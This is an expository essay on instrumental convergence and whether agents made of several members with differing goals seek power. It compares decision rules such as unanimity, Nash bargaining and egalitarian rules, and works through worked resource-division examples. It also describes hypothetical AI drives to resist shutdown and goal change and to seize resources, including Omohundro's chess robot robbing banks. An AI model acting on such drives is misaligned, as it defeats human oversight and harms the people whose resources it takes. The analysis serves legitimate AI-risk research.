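# Power-seeking in agents made of several members: coalitions, vetoes and bargaining

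## What composite agents are and why their appetite for power is disputed

A composite agent chooses by a rule that combines the preferences of several members, each with its own goal. One example is a committee that acts only when everyone agrees, and some writers hold that the human mind is another. Much of the literature calls the members "subagents". A well-known argument in the theory of AI risk is that a capable machine with almost any goal would gather resources and resist shutdown. That argument is based on an agent with one consistent goal, and researchers disagree about how much of it holds for composite agents.

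An agent might have two members, one that wants gardens and one that wants libraries. It holds 10 units of a resource, and each unit builds one garden or one library. Each member cares only about how many of its preferred kind are built. The agent might have a chance to take another 10 units from a neighbour, or its owner might want to switch it off before it builds anything or rewrite it to build hospitals. An agent that wanted only gardens would have an obvious reason to take the units and resist the owner. Whether the two-member agent has the same reason depends a good deal on how its members make decisions.

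The units represent power, which in this debate means the ability to bring about whichever of a wide range of outcomes one turns out to want.

### The argument for an agent with one goal

Omohundro (2008) gave the argument its familiar form in *The Basic AI Drives*. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His usual example, which he works through in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), is a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. The robot has a reason to acquire computing power to run its algorithms and money to pay for chess books and tutors, if necessary by breaking into computers or robbing banks. It has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. It will also resist having its goal changed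 to include playing checkers, because it would then play less chess. Acquiring resources, resisting shutdown and resisting changes of goal are the three behaviours in dispute when the agent is composite.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the claim more carefully and gave it its usual name, instrumental convergence. It means that certain intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent has a reason to survive, even if it doesn't value its own survival, as long as it expects to do more for its goal by continuing to exist. Bostrom considered keeping the goal itself intact more fundamental than survival, at least for software, which can copy itself and switch bodies. A copy with the same goal will carry on the work, but the original machine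 won't if its goal changes. He also argued that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers and defences for that planet.

Defenders of the thesis acknowledge its limits. *Instrumental convergence* suggests, as a rough threshold, that at least 90 per cent of possible utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes) should have their best available plan inside the class of plans in question. The thesis is about defaults, so it allows exceptions. Someone who treasures a particular oak will not fell it for timber, even if most other goals would favour doing so. A strategy also has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing.

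Resistance to goal change also has exceptions. Bostrom pointed out that an agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trade with it. Omohundro pointed out that a defeated military system would rather accept goals that preserve some of its original ones than be destroyed. Both cases are close to bargaining, though with outsiders rather than among an agent's own members.

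It is unsettled how strong the convergence is, even for one agent. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines what decision theory implies for an agent with randomly selected desires. Among other things, Gallow found biases towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance, though these biases are much weaker than a near-universal drive.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical model of why an agent would gather resources. Resources widen the range of actions open to an agent, and it can always leave them unused, so having more never hurts. The agent will therefore take any resources that return at least as much as it uses to get them, unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. The claim that more resources never hurt is less secure when the agent has a second member. For the gardens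 member, an eleventh unit in the common store is harmless only if it cannot strengthen the libraries member's position.

Omohundro and Bostrom both mentioned divided agents but did not develop the idea. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined a robot with two goals, playing chess and playing checkers, which it weighed in a single utility function. He added that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational, and he regarded this as a fault that a self-improving system would have reason to remove. Bostrom noted that a world government unsure of its own stability might decline to develop technologies that would make rebellion easier. The two remarks suggest different conclusions.

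### Four decision rules

The two members assign utilities u₁ and u₂ to each option. In the example, these are the number of gardens and the number of libraries.

A weighted sum gives each member a weight, w₁ and w₂, with the weights adding up to 1, and picks the option with the highest value of

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂.

A unanimity rule starts from a default, which is what happens if the members do not agree to do something else. The agent leaves the default for an option x only if

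u₁(x) ≥ u₁(default) and u₂(x) ≥ u₂(default),

with at least one of the two strictly greater. Each member thus has a veto.

Bargaining theory works with a disagreement point: the utilities d₁ and d₂ that the members would get if bargaining broke down. The rule that Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed picks, among the options that leave nobody below that point, the one that maximizes

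(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Nash derived the product from four conditions. The rule must not pick an outcome if another would make some member better off and none worse off. It must also treat members in symmetrical positions alike, give the same answer whatever scale is used for each member's utility, and keep its choice when an option it did not choose is removed.

A geometric average over members multiplies utilities where the weighted sum adds them, and uses the weights as exponents:

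u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂.

Scott Garrabrant has built an account of rationality around averages of this kind. When the weights are equal and utilities are measured from the disagreement point, the formula picks the same option as Nash bargaining.

The rules can lead to different uses of the same 10 units. Suppose the gardens member has a weight of 0.6 and the libraries member 0.4, and a standing plan builds three gardens and three libraries and leaves four units idle. That plan is both the default and the disagreement point.

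| Option | Weighted sum | Unanimity | Nash product | Geometric average over members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gardens, 3 libraries, 4 units idle | 3.0 | default | 0 | 3.0 |
| 10 gardens, 0 libraries | 6.0 | libraries member vetoes | ruled out | 0 |
| 8 gardens, 2 libraries | 5.6 | libraries member vetoes | ruled out | 4.6 |
| 6 gardens, 4 libraries | 5.2 | both accept | 3 | 5.1 |
| 5 gardens, 5 libraries | 5.0 | both accept | 4 | 5.0 |

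The weighted sum builds ten gardens and no libraries. It would do the same at weights of 0.51 and 0.49, because each unit moved from libraries to gardens would still raise the total slightly. If each additional garden mattered less to its member than the last, the sum might also have spread the units. The geometric average over members gives six gardens and four libraries, in proportion to the weights. Nash bargaining does not use the weights and splits the four idle units evenly, but its result depends on the fallback. If the standing plan built five gardens and one library, the result would be seven gardens and three libraries. Unanimity allows both the six-and-four and five-and-five plans without ranking them. Whichever is proposed first will remain, because switching to the other would leave one member with one fewer building.

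With fixed weights, the weighted sum is itself a single utility function. An agent that follows it behaves as an expected utility maximizer, meaning it ranks options by the probability-weighted average of one numerical score. Omohundro's argument applies to this agent as to any other expected utility maximizer, so the dispute is mostly about the remaining rules.

The geometric average over members also gives every option one number, but it departs from expected utility when outcomes are uncertain. With equal weights, ten gardens and no libraries scores 0, and so does ten libraries and no gardens. A fair coin toss between the two gives each member an expected 5 buildings, so if the agent takes the geometric average of those expectations, the toss scores 5. The agent then strictly prefers the toss to either of its outcomes, which no expected utility maximizer would do.

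An agent can also take a geometric average over chance outcomes rather than over its members. A coin toss between 4 units and 16 has an ordinary average of 10 and a geometric average of 8 (the square root of 4 × 16), so such an agent would choose a certain 9 over the toss. This caution about gambles doesn't imply fairness between members, and an agent with only one member could have it. The term "geometric maximizer" covers both kinds of agent, which makes it easy to credit one kind with the virtues of the other.

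### Improvements, ties and gaps

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. Moving from the standing plan to five gardens and five libraries is a Pareto improvement, but moving from there to six gardens and four libraries is not. An option is dominated if some available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The standing plan is dominated. Ten gardens and no library may be unfair, but it is not dominated, because every alternative is worse for the gardens member.

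Dominance matters a lot in this field because of the coherence argument. According to this argument, advanced agents will be expected utility maximizers, since any other agent pursues dominated strategies. If that were right, the more interesting kinds of composite agents would be temporary.

The unanimity rule can leave an agent with no preference between two options even though the agent is not indifferent between them. For example, an agent that follows the rule has no preference between six gardens with four libraries and five of each. If half a library is added to the first option, the gardens member still does better with the first option and the libraries member with the second, so the agent still has no preference. A lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one option is called a preferential gap, and preferences that contain such gaps are called incomplete. An agent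 that used the weighted sum with equal weights would instead be indifferent between the original options, since both score 5, and would prefer the first once half a library was added.

The distinction also affects behaviour. An indifferent agent will swap one option for the other and back as long as the swap is free, whereas the unanimity agent keeps whichever it has. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) interprets such gaps in preference as a real preference for keeping the current option, and models agents that have them as committees whose members must all agree.

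### What may count as a composite agent

The definition requires members with preferences and a rule that combines them, and quite different systems may satisfy it. In a committee, both are written down. In a company, the members might be departments, managers or shareholders, and the rule is part vote and part chain of command. In a market, the members are traders and the rule is mutually acceptable exchange. Wentworth uses markets to show that a system can be efficient and still lack a utility function of its own. A market can lack one because trading shifts wealth between traders, which changes what the market as a whole will hold, and the traders never spontaneously agree to redistribute their wealth. In a mind with several drives, the members are harder to identify, and the rule is even harder to identify than the members.

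AI agents working on a shared task may make joint decisions through a coordinating program, a vote or a negotiation. Without some such rule, they are separate agents and don't form a composite one. Counting the members can also be difficult. Bostrom suggested that software able to copy itself and exchange memories might be better classified by final values than by bodies or personalities. By that measure, a thousand copies with one goal would count as one member, and a single machine with two goals would count as two.

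"Subagent" also has two readings, which writers sometimes conflate. On the descriptive reading, an agent chooses as if it had members, and the members are a way to summarize its choices. On the mechanistic reading, the agent has real parts that pursue goals of their own. Evidence for the descriptive reading is easy to find. Wentworth argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they are not circular, so the fit of a committee model is almost no evidence about how the agent works internally. For people, he leans towards the mechanistic reading and would bet that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several negotiating optimizers rather than a single one. He presents this as a guess, without such a scan to support it.

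Some arguments about power require the members to be real parts of the agent, and others do not. A real libraries member could hide information from the gardens member, hold out for a larger share, or try to get rid of it. A member that exists only in the description can do none of these things, so an argument that members compete for control requires real parts. An argument that vetoes make an agent stay put concerns only which options the agent takes, so it can hold even if the members exist only in the description.

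Writers hold four views on whether composite agents seek power. One view is that the members will agree on gaining power whatever else they disagree about, because 20 units of resources can build more gardens and more libraries than 10 can. Another is that vetoes restrain a composite agent, since any member can keep it at its default. Some writers expect agents that bargain, or that average geometrically over their members, to be more cooperative than agents that maximize a sum. Others expect rivalry between members to make the agent expand, as each member tries to get resources before the others can.

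## The view that members with different goals will agree to gain power

Members who disagree about how to use a resource can still all want more of it. Suppose the two members have agreed to split their 10 units evenly, which gives five gardens and five libraries. With the neighbour's 10 units the agent would have 20, and an even split would give ten of each, so both members vote to take the neighbour's units. Neither has to value power for its own sake or see any merit in the other's goal. Any other division of the 20 that gives each member more than five would also win both votes.

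The general argument compares the pairs of utilities (u₁, u₂) that the agent can reach before and after it gains a resource. If the larger set available afterwards contains a pair that is better for both members than their present settlement, any rule that respects Pareto improvements will lead the agent to take the resource. This includes the unanimity rule, because neither member has a reason to use its veto. Vetoes protect the members from each other but don't protect the neighbour, because only members have a vote.

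### A model of resource gathering, with one goal and with two

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of a single agent shows how much of this can be proved. The model divides the world into regions, each with a state that the agent's actions can change. The agent allocates a pool of resources among the regions, and the allocation determines which actions it can take in each. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent picks the whole sequence of actions that maximizes its utility, which is a sum with one term for each region, counted at the end.

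The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that gives back whatever resources it borrows and produces some new ones. Solar panels are an example, since they cost energy to make and later repay it. Let u be the most the agent can achieve in all the other regions without drawing on region i, and let U(b) be the value of a plan b for those other regions that a cheap lunch in region i would pay for. If the agent is indifferent to region i and

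U(b) > u,

then every optimal plan extracts resources from region i. A further theorem covers regions that the agent does care about. If the state of region i can change its utility by at most Δ, the same conclusion follows whenever

U(b) > u + Δ.

Much of this carries over to an agent with two members. The part of the proof about resources doesn't depend on utility: it shows that an agent can add a cheap lunch to a plan without changing anything in other regions. If both members are indifferent to the region, the addition makes neither of them worse off. The part about utility is harder to extend, because a single agent only has to exceed one utility, u, while two members have a range of undominated plans, from ten gardens and no libraries to the reverse. The new resources have to improve each of these plans for one member without harming the other. In the example they do, because the agent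 can keep any existing plan and build more. Every undominated plan therefore takes the neighbour's units.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also worked through a toy case that is easy to adapt, the Bit Universe. Each region is a string of m bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and switching a bit between 0 and 1 uses one unit. The agent wants every bit outside one region, h, to be 1, and is indifferent to the bits in h. If at least m bits outside h start as 0, every optimal plan burns all the bits in h, or all but one.

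Dividing the goal between two members doesn't protect a region that neither of them cares about. Suppose one member wants 1s in half of the regions other than h, and a second member wants them in the rest. If a plan leaves two bits in region h intact and some bit elsewhere at 0, the agent could burn one of those two bits and use the energy to turn the 0 into a 1, which would please one member without hurting the other. If the plan leaves no 0s elsewhere, the agent must have burnt bits outside region h for energy, and it could have spared one of them by burning the two in region h instead. In both cases, the plan that leaves region h alone is dominated.

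Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that, even for one agent, the model gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations, because it relies on substantial assumptions about the environment, such as separate regions with particular rules for how resources grow. The model also doesn't address whether members of a composite agent could divert resources once they arrive, because its agent fixes its whole plan in advance and then carries it out.

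### Four conditions for agreement

The argument is easiest for a resource that serves more than one goal, such as money, energy or computing power. Tarsney measures power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. He proves that if this range widens in every direction, an expected utility maximizer with almost any goal will choose the wider range. He adds that real resources fit this description only with considerable idealization.

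Both members may still have reason to vote for acquiring a resource with a single use if it frees up a general one. If the neighbour's 10 units could build only gardens, the agent could build ten gardens with them and put all 10 of its own units into libraries. But if the members' shares of the original stock are fixed, the libraries member gains nothing. If acquiring the new units also used up one unit from each member's share, that member would have four libraries instead of five and would vote no.

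Members may also agree that they want more power but disagree about which kind. Tarsney's paper gives an example, presented here with the number of outcomes set at four. Without any power, the four outcomes are equally likely. One kind of power rules out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another kind raises the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. A member that is content with every outcome but one prefers to rule that one out, because this raises its chance of a good result from 3/4 to 1, while boosting an outcome would raise it only to 5/6. A member that wants only one outcome prefers to boost it, because this raises its chance from 1/4 to 1/2, while ruling out another outcome would raise it only to 1/3. If the outcome the first member dreads isn't the one the second wants, both prefer either kind of power to none. Under a unanimity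 rule, they would keep whichever kind came up first.

Agreement also depends on the members settling the division in advance and trusting that it will be kept. Suppose the gardens member would have custody of the new stock. If the two could not agree afterwards on how to divide it, the gardens member would keep 12 of the 20 units, the libraries member would get nothing and the other 8 would go to waste. Nash bargaining from that fallback splits the 8 units evenly, so the gardens member ends up with 16 and the libraries member with 4. The libraries member has five libraries now, so it votes no, but it would vote yes if it were reliably promised ten. A contract that bundles the acquisition with the later division would solve the problem if the members could enforce it.

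In this case the agent's power over the world grows while one member's power over the agent shrinks. Tarsney points out that power need not be rivalrous. If a group is ordering pizza and everyone would go along with any suggestion, each person has complete power over the toppings. If people insist on different toppings, one person's power limits another's. Members with different goals are usually in the second situation, so they have reason to care who controls a new resource as well as how large it is. They may also spend resources to improve their own bargaining position.

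The downsides of gaining the resource must not fall on one member alone. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on what it takes for an AI to seek power, argues that an incentive from one part of an agent's motivations isn't enough to make seeking power rational overall. That also depends on what the agent would have to do along the way, how likely it is to fail, how bad failure would be and how good its best alternative is. Under a unanimity rule, every member has to favour seeking power after weighing these factors for itself.

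The neighbour's units might lie under a meadow that the gardens member values as much as six gardens, and extracting the units would destroy the meadow. If the members split the 20 units evenly, the gardens member gains five gardens but loses the equivalent of six, so it refuses. If it gets 12 units and the libraries member gets 8, it gains seven and loses six, while the libraries member gains three, so both agree. If the libraries member also valued the meadow as much as six libraries, their combined loss of 12 would exceed the 10 units on offer, and no split would satisfy both. This is the theorem about regions the agent cares about, with a separate Δ for each member.

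A larger prize makes compensation easier. If the meadow covered 100 units, both members could be attached to it and still come out well ahead. Tarsney likewise concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents with many rivals. But under a unanimity rule, one member that would accept no compensation for robbing the neighbour is enough to block the plan, however large the prize. If the attempt is risky, the outcome also depends on how the members and the rule treat gambles.

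Finally, the members' goals must not be exact opposites. If the libraries member cared only about having as few gardens as possible, every change that pleased one member would displease the other, and no use of the extra units would win both votes. Two members with goals chosen at random rarely conflict this completely, because a small shared interest is enough to let both gain. For example, if the libraries member's utility is the number of libraries minus the number of gardens, spending the 10 new units on two more gardens and eight more libraries raises its utility by 6 and the gardens member's by 2.

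Three or more members can deadlock even if no two of them have opposite goals. If three members each want their own flag on a single flagpole, no change in which flag flies can benefit them all, because raising one member's chance lowers the others' combined chance. The same is true of goals about rank or relative share. When goals are nearly opposed, the joint gain may be so small that a minor drawback outweighs it.

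### When a larger set of options leaves a member worse off

The main technical objection is that a member may lose when the agent gains more options, even if one of the available outcomes would be better for everyone, because the agent's rule may not choose that outcome. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed an alternative to Nash's rule that avoids one form of this problem.

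Suppose that breakdown gives both members 0 and that the agent can reach any pair of utilities in the area with corners at

(0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0).

The points between the corners represent coin tosses and other lotteries over the options. The Nash product is largest at (0.75, 0.75), where it is 0.5625. A new resource then enlarges the area to the one with corners at

(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0).

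The enlargement keeps every old option and adds some that both members prefer to the old settlement, such as (0.8, 0.76). But the Nash product is largest at (1, 0.7), where it is 0.7. The second member's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7, so it would veto the enlargement if it could.

The reason is that the new resource makes it possible to help the first member with little loss to the second. Along the new edge, moving from (0.75, 0.775) to (1, 0.7) raises the first member's utility by a third and lowers the second's by less than a tenth. Maximizing the Nash product favors large proportional gains, so the rule selects (1, 0.7). Maximizing an equally weighted sum of utilities would select the same point, since it also has the highest total. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that both rules fail even the weak requirement that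 nobody should lose from an enlargement that leaves each member's highest possible utility unchanged. Here, that maximum is 1 for each member in both areas.

Economists had already questioned one of the conditions behind Nash's rule, that removing an option the rule did not choose should not change its choice. According to Thomson's *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (2022), Nash had some misgivings about this condition. Luce and Raiffa criticized it in 1957 because the removal of options can be biased in favour of one party, which seems to call for an adjustment to the outcome.

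### Side payments and the egalitarian rule

The second member would drop its objection if the first could compensate it. In the enlarged area, the two utilities add up to as much as 1.7, up from 1.5. If the members can transfer utility one for one, Nash bargaining divides the total evenly, and each member's share rises from 0.75 to 0.85. People can often compensate each other with money, but a member of a composite agent can offer only things that the other wants, such as a larger share of some other resource.

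Both members also gain if they bargain over the enlargement with their existing settlement of (0.75, 0.75) as the disagreement point. Nash bargaining then gives roughly (0.79, 0.76). The second member loses only if the enlargement also reopens the old settlement, so that failing to agree would again leave both with nothing.

The agent could also follow a rule under which an enlargement never harms anyone. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule only partly meets this condition. It gives the members gains in proportion to the most each could get, which in the enlarged area is about 0.77 each. But a member can still lose when an enlargement raises the most the other could get. Suppose both members can have 1, and a new resource lets the first have as much as 3 if the second has nothing, with a straight-line trade-off in between. The rule then moves the outcome from (1, 1) to (1.8, 0.6), so the second member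 loses.

Kalai (1977) introduced the egalitarian rule in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. The rule gives every member the same gain over the disagreement point and makes that gain as large as possible. More options never lower the largest equal gain, so no member has a reason to veto them. Kıbrıs presents a proof that the egalitarian rule is the only one with this property that also treats members in symmetrical positions alike, ignores constants added to a member's utility and never settles on an outcome when another would be better for everyone. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) reached a similar result for settings where smaller groups of members can act together.

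| Rule | Before the enlargement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining, or geometric average over members with equal weights | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.70) |
| Sum with equal weights | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.70) |
| Nash bargaining with side payments | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.85, 0.85) |
| Nash bargaining from the old settlement | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.79, 0.76) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.77, 0.77) |
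| Egalitarian | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.77, 0.77) |

The egalitarian guarantee requires comparing utilities between members, which Nash's rule avoids. When the members divide 10 units with nothing as their fallback, equal gains mean five gardens and five libraries. If the agent starts counting each garden as 2 points for the gardens member instead of 1, equal gains mean 3⅓ gardens and 6⅔ libraries, even though that member's preferences haven't changed. Someone has to decide how much a garden for one member counts against a library for the other, and the members have good reason to argue about it.

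The rule can also waste resources. If the agent had 10 general units and the neighbour had 30 that could build only gardens, the largest equal gain would be 10 gardens and 10 libraries. Twenty of the neighbour's units would be useless to the agent under this rule, even though the gardens member could use them without reducing the number of libraries.

With three or more members, no rule can treat the members alike, waste nothing, and ensure that no member loses when the agent gains power. Suppose three members each want a different project, and the agent can fund the third project together with either of the other two. A rule that wastes nothing will certainly fund the third project. If the agent gains the ability to fund any two of the three, equal treatment gives each project a two-thirds chance, so the third member would prefer the agent not to gain this ability. The problem is therefore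 not limited to Nash's formula.

### Resources and rules that the argument covers

The objection has much less force when the members are only dividing a single resource. Suppose each member cares only about its own share, each additional unit is worth no more to it than the one before, and the fallback stays fixed. Nash bargaining then sets the shares so that one more unit would increase each member's gain over the fallback by the same percentage. That percentage shrinks as a member's share grows. If the stock grew but only one member's share rose, the two percentages would no longer be equal, so both shares must rise and both members will vote for more. Lahiri (1992), in *Resource Monotonicity of Bargaining Solutions*, also found that, under suitable assumptions, the main bargaining solutions behave well when a single buyer faces a single seller.

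Money, energy and computing power come closest to this case, and they also come up most often in arguments about AI risk. The argument that members will agree is weaker for a technology that serves one goal much better than another, for an asset that strengthens whichever member holds it, and for anything whose acquisition destroys something a member values.

Whether the agent acquires a resource also depends on the rule it uses to combine its members' goals. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum doesn't need its members' agreement, so it will acquire a resource whenever the total rises, even if one member loses. Nash bargaining gives the same result when the members bargain once over complete plans, including the plan to acquire the resource. In the example with corners, such an agent would take the resource and settle at (1, 0.7), because the second member would get nothing if bargaining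 broke down. No member of an egalitarian agent opposes gaining resources, but the agent has no use for resources that cannot raise every member's gain.

Under a unanimity rule, the order of decisions matters. If the members vote on a single package that covers both acquiring a resource and dividing the proceeds, they can accept any package that leaves each of them better off. If they vote on the acquisition first and divide the proceeds later, a member will refuse any resource that it expects to weaken its bargaining position in the division, however much the agent as a whole would gain.

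## Vetoes and incomplete preferences as a brake on power

Some acquisitions help one member at another's expense. Suppose one member wants gardens and the other wants libraries. The agent has five of each, and its neighbour owns a plant nursery. Taking the nursery would add three gardens, but the agent would have to demolish a library to make room, so the libraries member votes no. The gardens member could offer something in return, but the nursery's plants can't be used to build libraries and it has nothing else to give. Under a unanimity rule, the agent leaves the nursery alone.

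Wentworth's committee model in *Why Subagents?* suggests that this kind of restraint could be common. In the model, the agent switches from one option to another only if no member likes the new option less. The smallest number of members that can reproduce the agent's preferences is called the order dimension. Each extra member adds another possible veto. If each of ten members independently had a one-in-five chance of losing from an acquisition, only about 11 per cent of acquisitions would avoid a veto.

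The vetoes restrain change, though, so they restrain power only if the agent starts without it. If the agent already had the nursery, with eight gardens and four libraries, the gardens member would veto giving it back. Wentworth calls such preferences path-dependent, because what the agent will accept depends on how it got where it is. He gives the example of someone who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, and Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. An agent that gathered resources while its members still agreed would keep them once the members disagreed, much as governments with many veto players tend to keep existing policies.

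Vetoes can also block gains that both members want. Suppose the neighbour also has a timber yard, and taking it would add three libraries but remove a garden. The gardens member vetoes that. Taking both properties would give the agent seven gardens and seven libraries, which both members prefer to five of each. But if the opportunities come up separately and the members vote on each one by itself, the agent takes neither.

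### A contract to waive vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that committees will tend to bargain their vetoes away for this reason. Wentworth had previously held that an agent could have incomplete preferences without pursuing a dominated strategy, and he credits Nate Soares with changing his mind. The new argument uses an example in which two people, John and David, share a pizza. Their utilities are:

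| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

They have one pizza at a time and receive a few random offers to swap it for another. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza.

John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy because it would take him from 2 to 1, although David would go from 1 to 3. David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni because it would take him from 3 to 2, although John would go from 1 to 3. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. No utility function can represent this pattern, because it would have to treat each missing preference as a tie. Mushroom would then tie with anchovy, and anchovy with pepperoni, so mushroom would also tie with pepperoni, which contradicts their shared preference for pepperoni.

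John and David can fix this by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John promises not to veto the move from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto the move from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now have a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

The contract can still be a bad deal for one of them if one kind of offer is much more common than the other. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that they have mushroom and get an offer of anchovy, and a 90 per cent chance that they have anchovy and get an offer of pepperoni. With the vetoes in place, David's expected utility is

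0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8.

If both waive their vetoes, it falls to

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1,

so David won't sign.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. When the two sign, a random draw settles whether each waiver takes effect, with the odds set so that anchovy remains exactly as likely as before. Here, John's waiver always takes effect, which raises the chance of anchovy by 10 percentage points. David's takes effect with a probability of one in nine, which lowers it by 10 points. Overall, a 10 per cent chance of mushroom becomes a 10 per cent chance of pepperoni. David's expected utility rises from 2.8 to 2.9 and John's from 1.1 to 1.2.

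To find suitable odds in other cases, they can start with both waivers certain to take effect and check whether anchovy is more or less likely than before. If it is more likely, they lower the probability of John's waiver until anchovy is as likely as it was originally. If it is less likely, they lower the probability of David's waiver instead.

The general argument covers any agent with a preferential gap, meaning that it prefers some option B to another option A but has no preference between either of them and a third option, C. A randomized contract can then shift some probability from A to B while leaving C as likely as before. If an agent has no such gap, its missing preferences behave like ties, and a utility function can represent its choices. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only utility maximizers are stable, because any other agent can still gain by signing a contract. They add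 that an outsider could earn a share of the gains by arranging the contract.

Whether the randomized contract is an improvement depends on how the agent compares gambles. If John and David start with mushroom, the contract gives them anchovy. If they start with anchovy, it gives them either anchovy or pepperoni. They never get a pizza that both prefer to the one they would otherwise have had, so the improvement appears only in the overall probabilities. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that in cases with this structure a rational agent must prefer the gamble with the better overall probabilities. A rival principle would allow the agent to decline the contract, because declining never leads to an outcome it prefers less.

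John and David don't need to settle that dispute, because signing raises each man's own expected utility. If an agent's members are only a way of describing its choices, it has no such individuals to consult, so it has reason to sign only if it accepts the principle that Francis and Gustafsson defend.

### How a contract releases acquisitions

The nursery and the timber yard fit the same pattern. Five gardens and five libraries correspond to mushroom, eight gardens and four libraries to anchovy, and seven of each to pepperoni. If the libraries member waives its veto over the nursery and the gardens member waives its veto over the timber yard, the agent takes both.

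The contract can also work when neither opportunity is certain. Suppose the nursery becomes available with a probability of 0.9 and the timber yard with a probability of 0.3, and each member cares about the expected number of its own buildings. If both waivers always took effect, the gardens member would gain an expected 2.4 gardens, but the libraries member would only break even:

−1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.

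If the libraries member's waiver took effect only half the time, the expected gains would be 1.05 gardens and 0.45 libraries, so both members would sign. The agent would have taken neither property with vetoes, but with the contract it takes an average of 0.75 of them, and the neighbour bears the loss.

A contract can't remove every veto. If there were no timber yard, or if every property within reach helped gardens and hurt libraries, the libraries member would gain nothing by waiving its veto. Vetoes are therefore most likely to survive when the available options all hurt the same member.

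### The limits of the contract argument

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it. One is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but are myopic when they trade, accepting a pizza only if they like it better than the one they have. This combination would be odd in most agents, but it could arise if a designer, evolution or a training process had set the agent's preferences in advance.

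The two members could instead value each pizza partly for what they might trade it for later. Mushroom would be worth a lot if many vegetarians were offering sausage in exchange for it. But its value would fall as time ran out, or if the members learned that there were fewer vegetarians than they had thought. A contract that fixed one ranking of the toppings would then be too rigid, and the members would have to agree on a policy for responding to new information.

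The argument also depends on the members having the same beliefs about future offers. In the property example, the libraries member might put the chance of the timber yard becoming available at 0.1 rather than 0.3. It would then expect to lose 0.15 libraries under the contract with the half-strength waiver, so it would refuse to sign. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between the members might overcome such disagreements.

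Finally, there are usually many contracts that would benefit both members, and the members may fail to agree on which one to make. Wentworth and Lorell think this failure is the only way a system free to make any contract could be left with dominated preferences.

The contract also has to be binding, like an agreement on dividing a new resource. This is because once the agent has the nursery, the gardens member would do better to veto the timber yard and keep eight gardens instead of seven. Mistrust between members therefore helps keep the vetoes in place, as do differing beliefs and failed negotiations. An agent whose members understood and trusted each other better would have fewer of these obstacles to acquiring power.

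### Foresight in place of contracts

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without completing its preferences. He has a practical interest in the question because he has proposed preferential gaps as a way to build agents that accept shutdown. He objects that the contract argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a myopic veto rule. Under this rule, an agent rejects any trade that some member dislikes, without considering where the trade might lead.

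The standard test case is the single-sweetening money pump. Suppose the agent can reach the timber yard only through the nursery. It then faces up to two choices:

1. It can stay with five gardens and five libraries (A), or take the nursery and have eight and four (B).
2. If it took the nursery, it can stop there, or also take the timber yard and have seven and seven (A+).

The agent prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them. Under the myopic veto rule, the libraries member blocks the first step, so the agent ends up with A when it could have had A+. "Sweetening" refers to the improvement from A to A+.

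In a souring version, the second step leads from B to A−, which has four gardens and five libraries and is slightly worse than A. The myopic veto rule is safe here because the agent never leaves A. An agent that was willing to trade across every gap could go from A to B and then to A−, ending up with one garden fewer than it started with.

Thornley's policy prevents this by forbidding the agent to settle on an option that it prefers less than one it has already turned down. The agent will not accept A− once it has given up A. It only needs to remember the options it has rejected. It still has no general preference between B and A−, and it could choose either if A had never been available.

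Under the policy, the agent considers past options, but in the sweetening case it must also look ahead. Thornley covers both with a rule about whole sequences of trades. The agent rules out a sequence if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for at least one, then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. This rules out staying at A, which is worse than going on to A+, so the agent takes the nursery.

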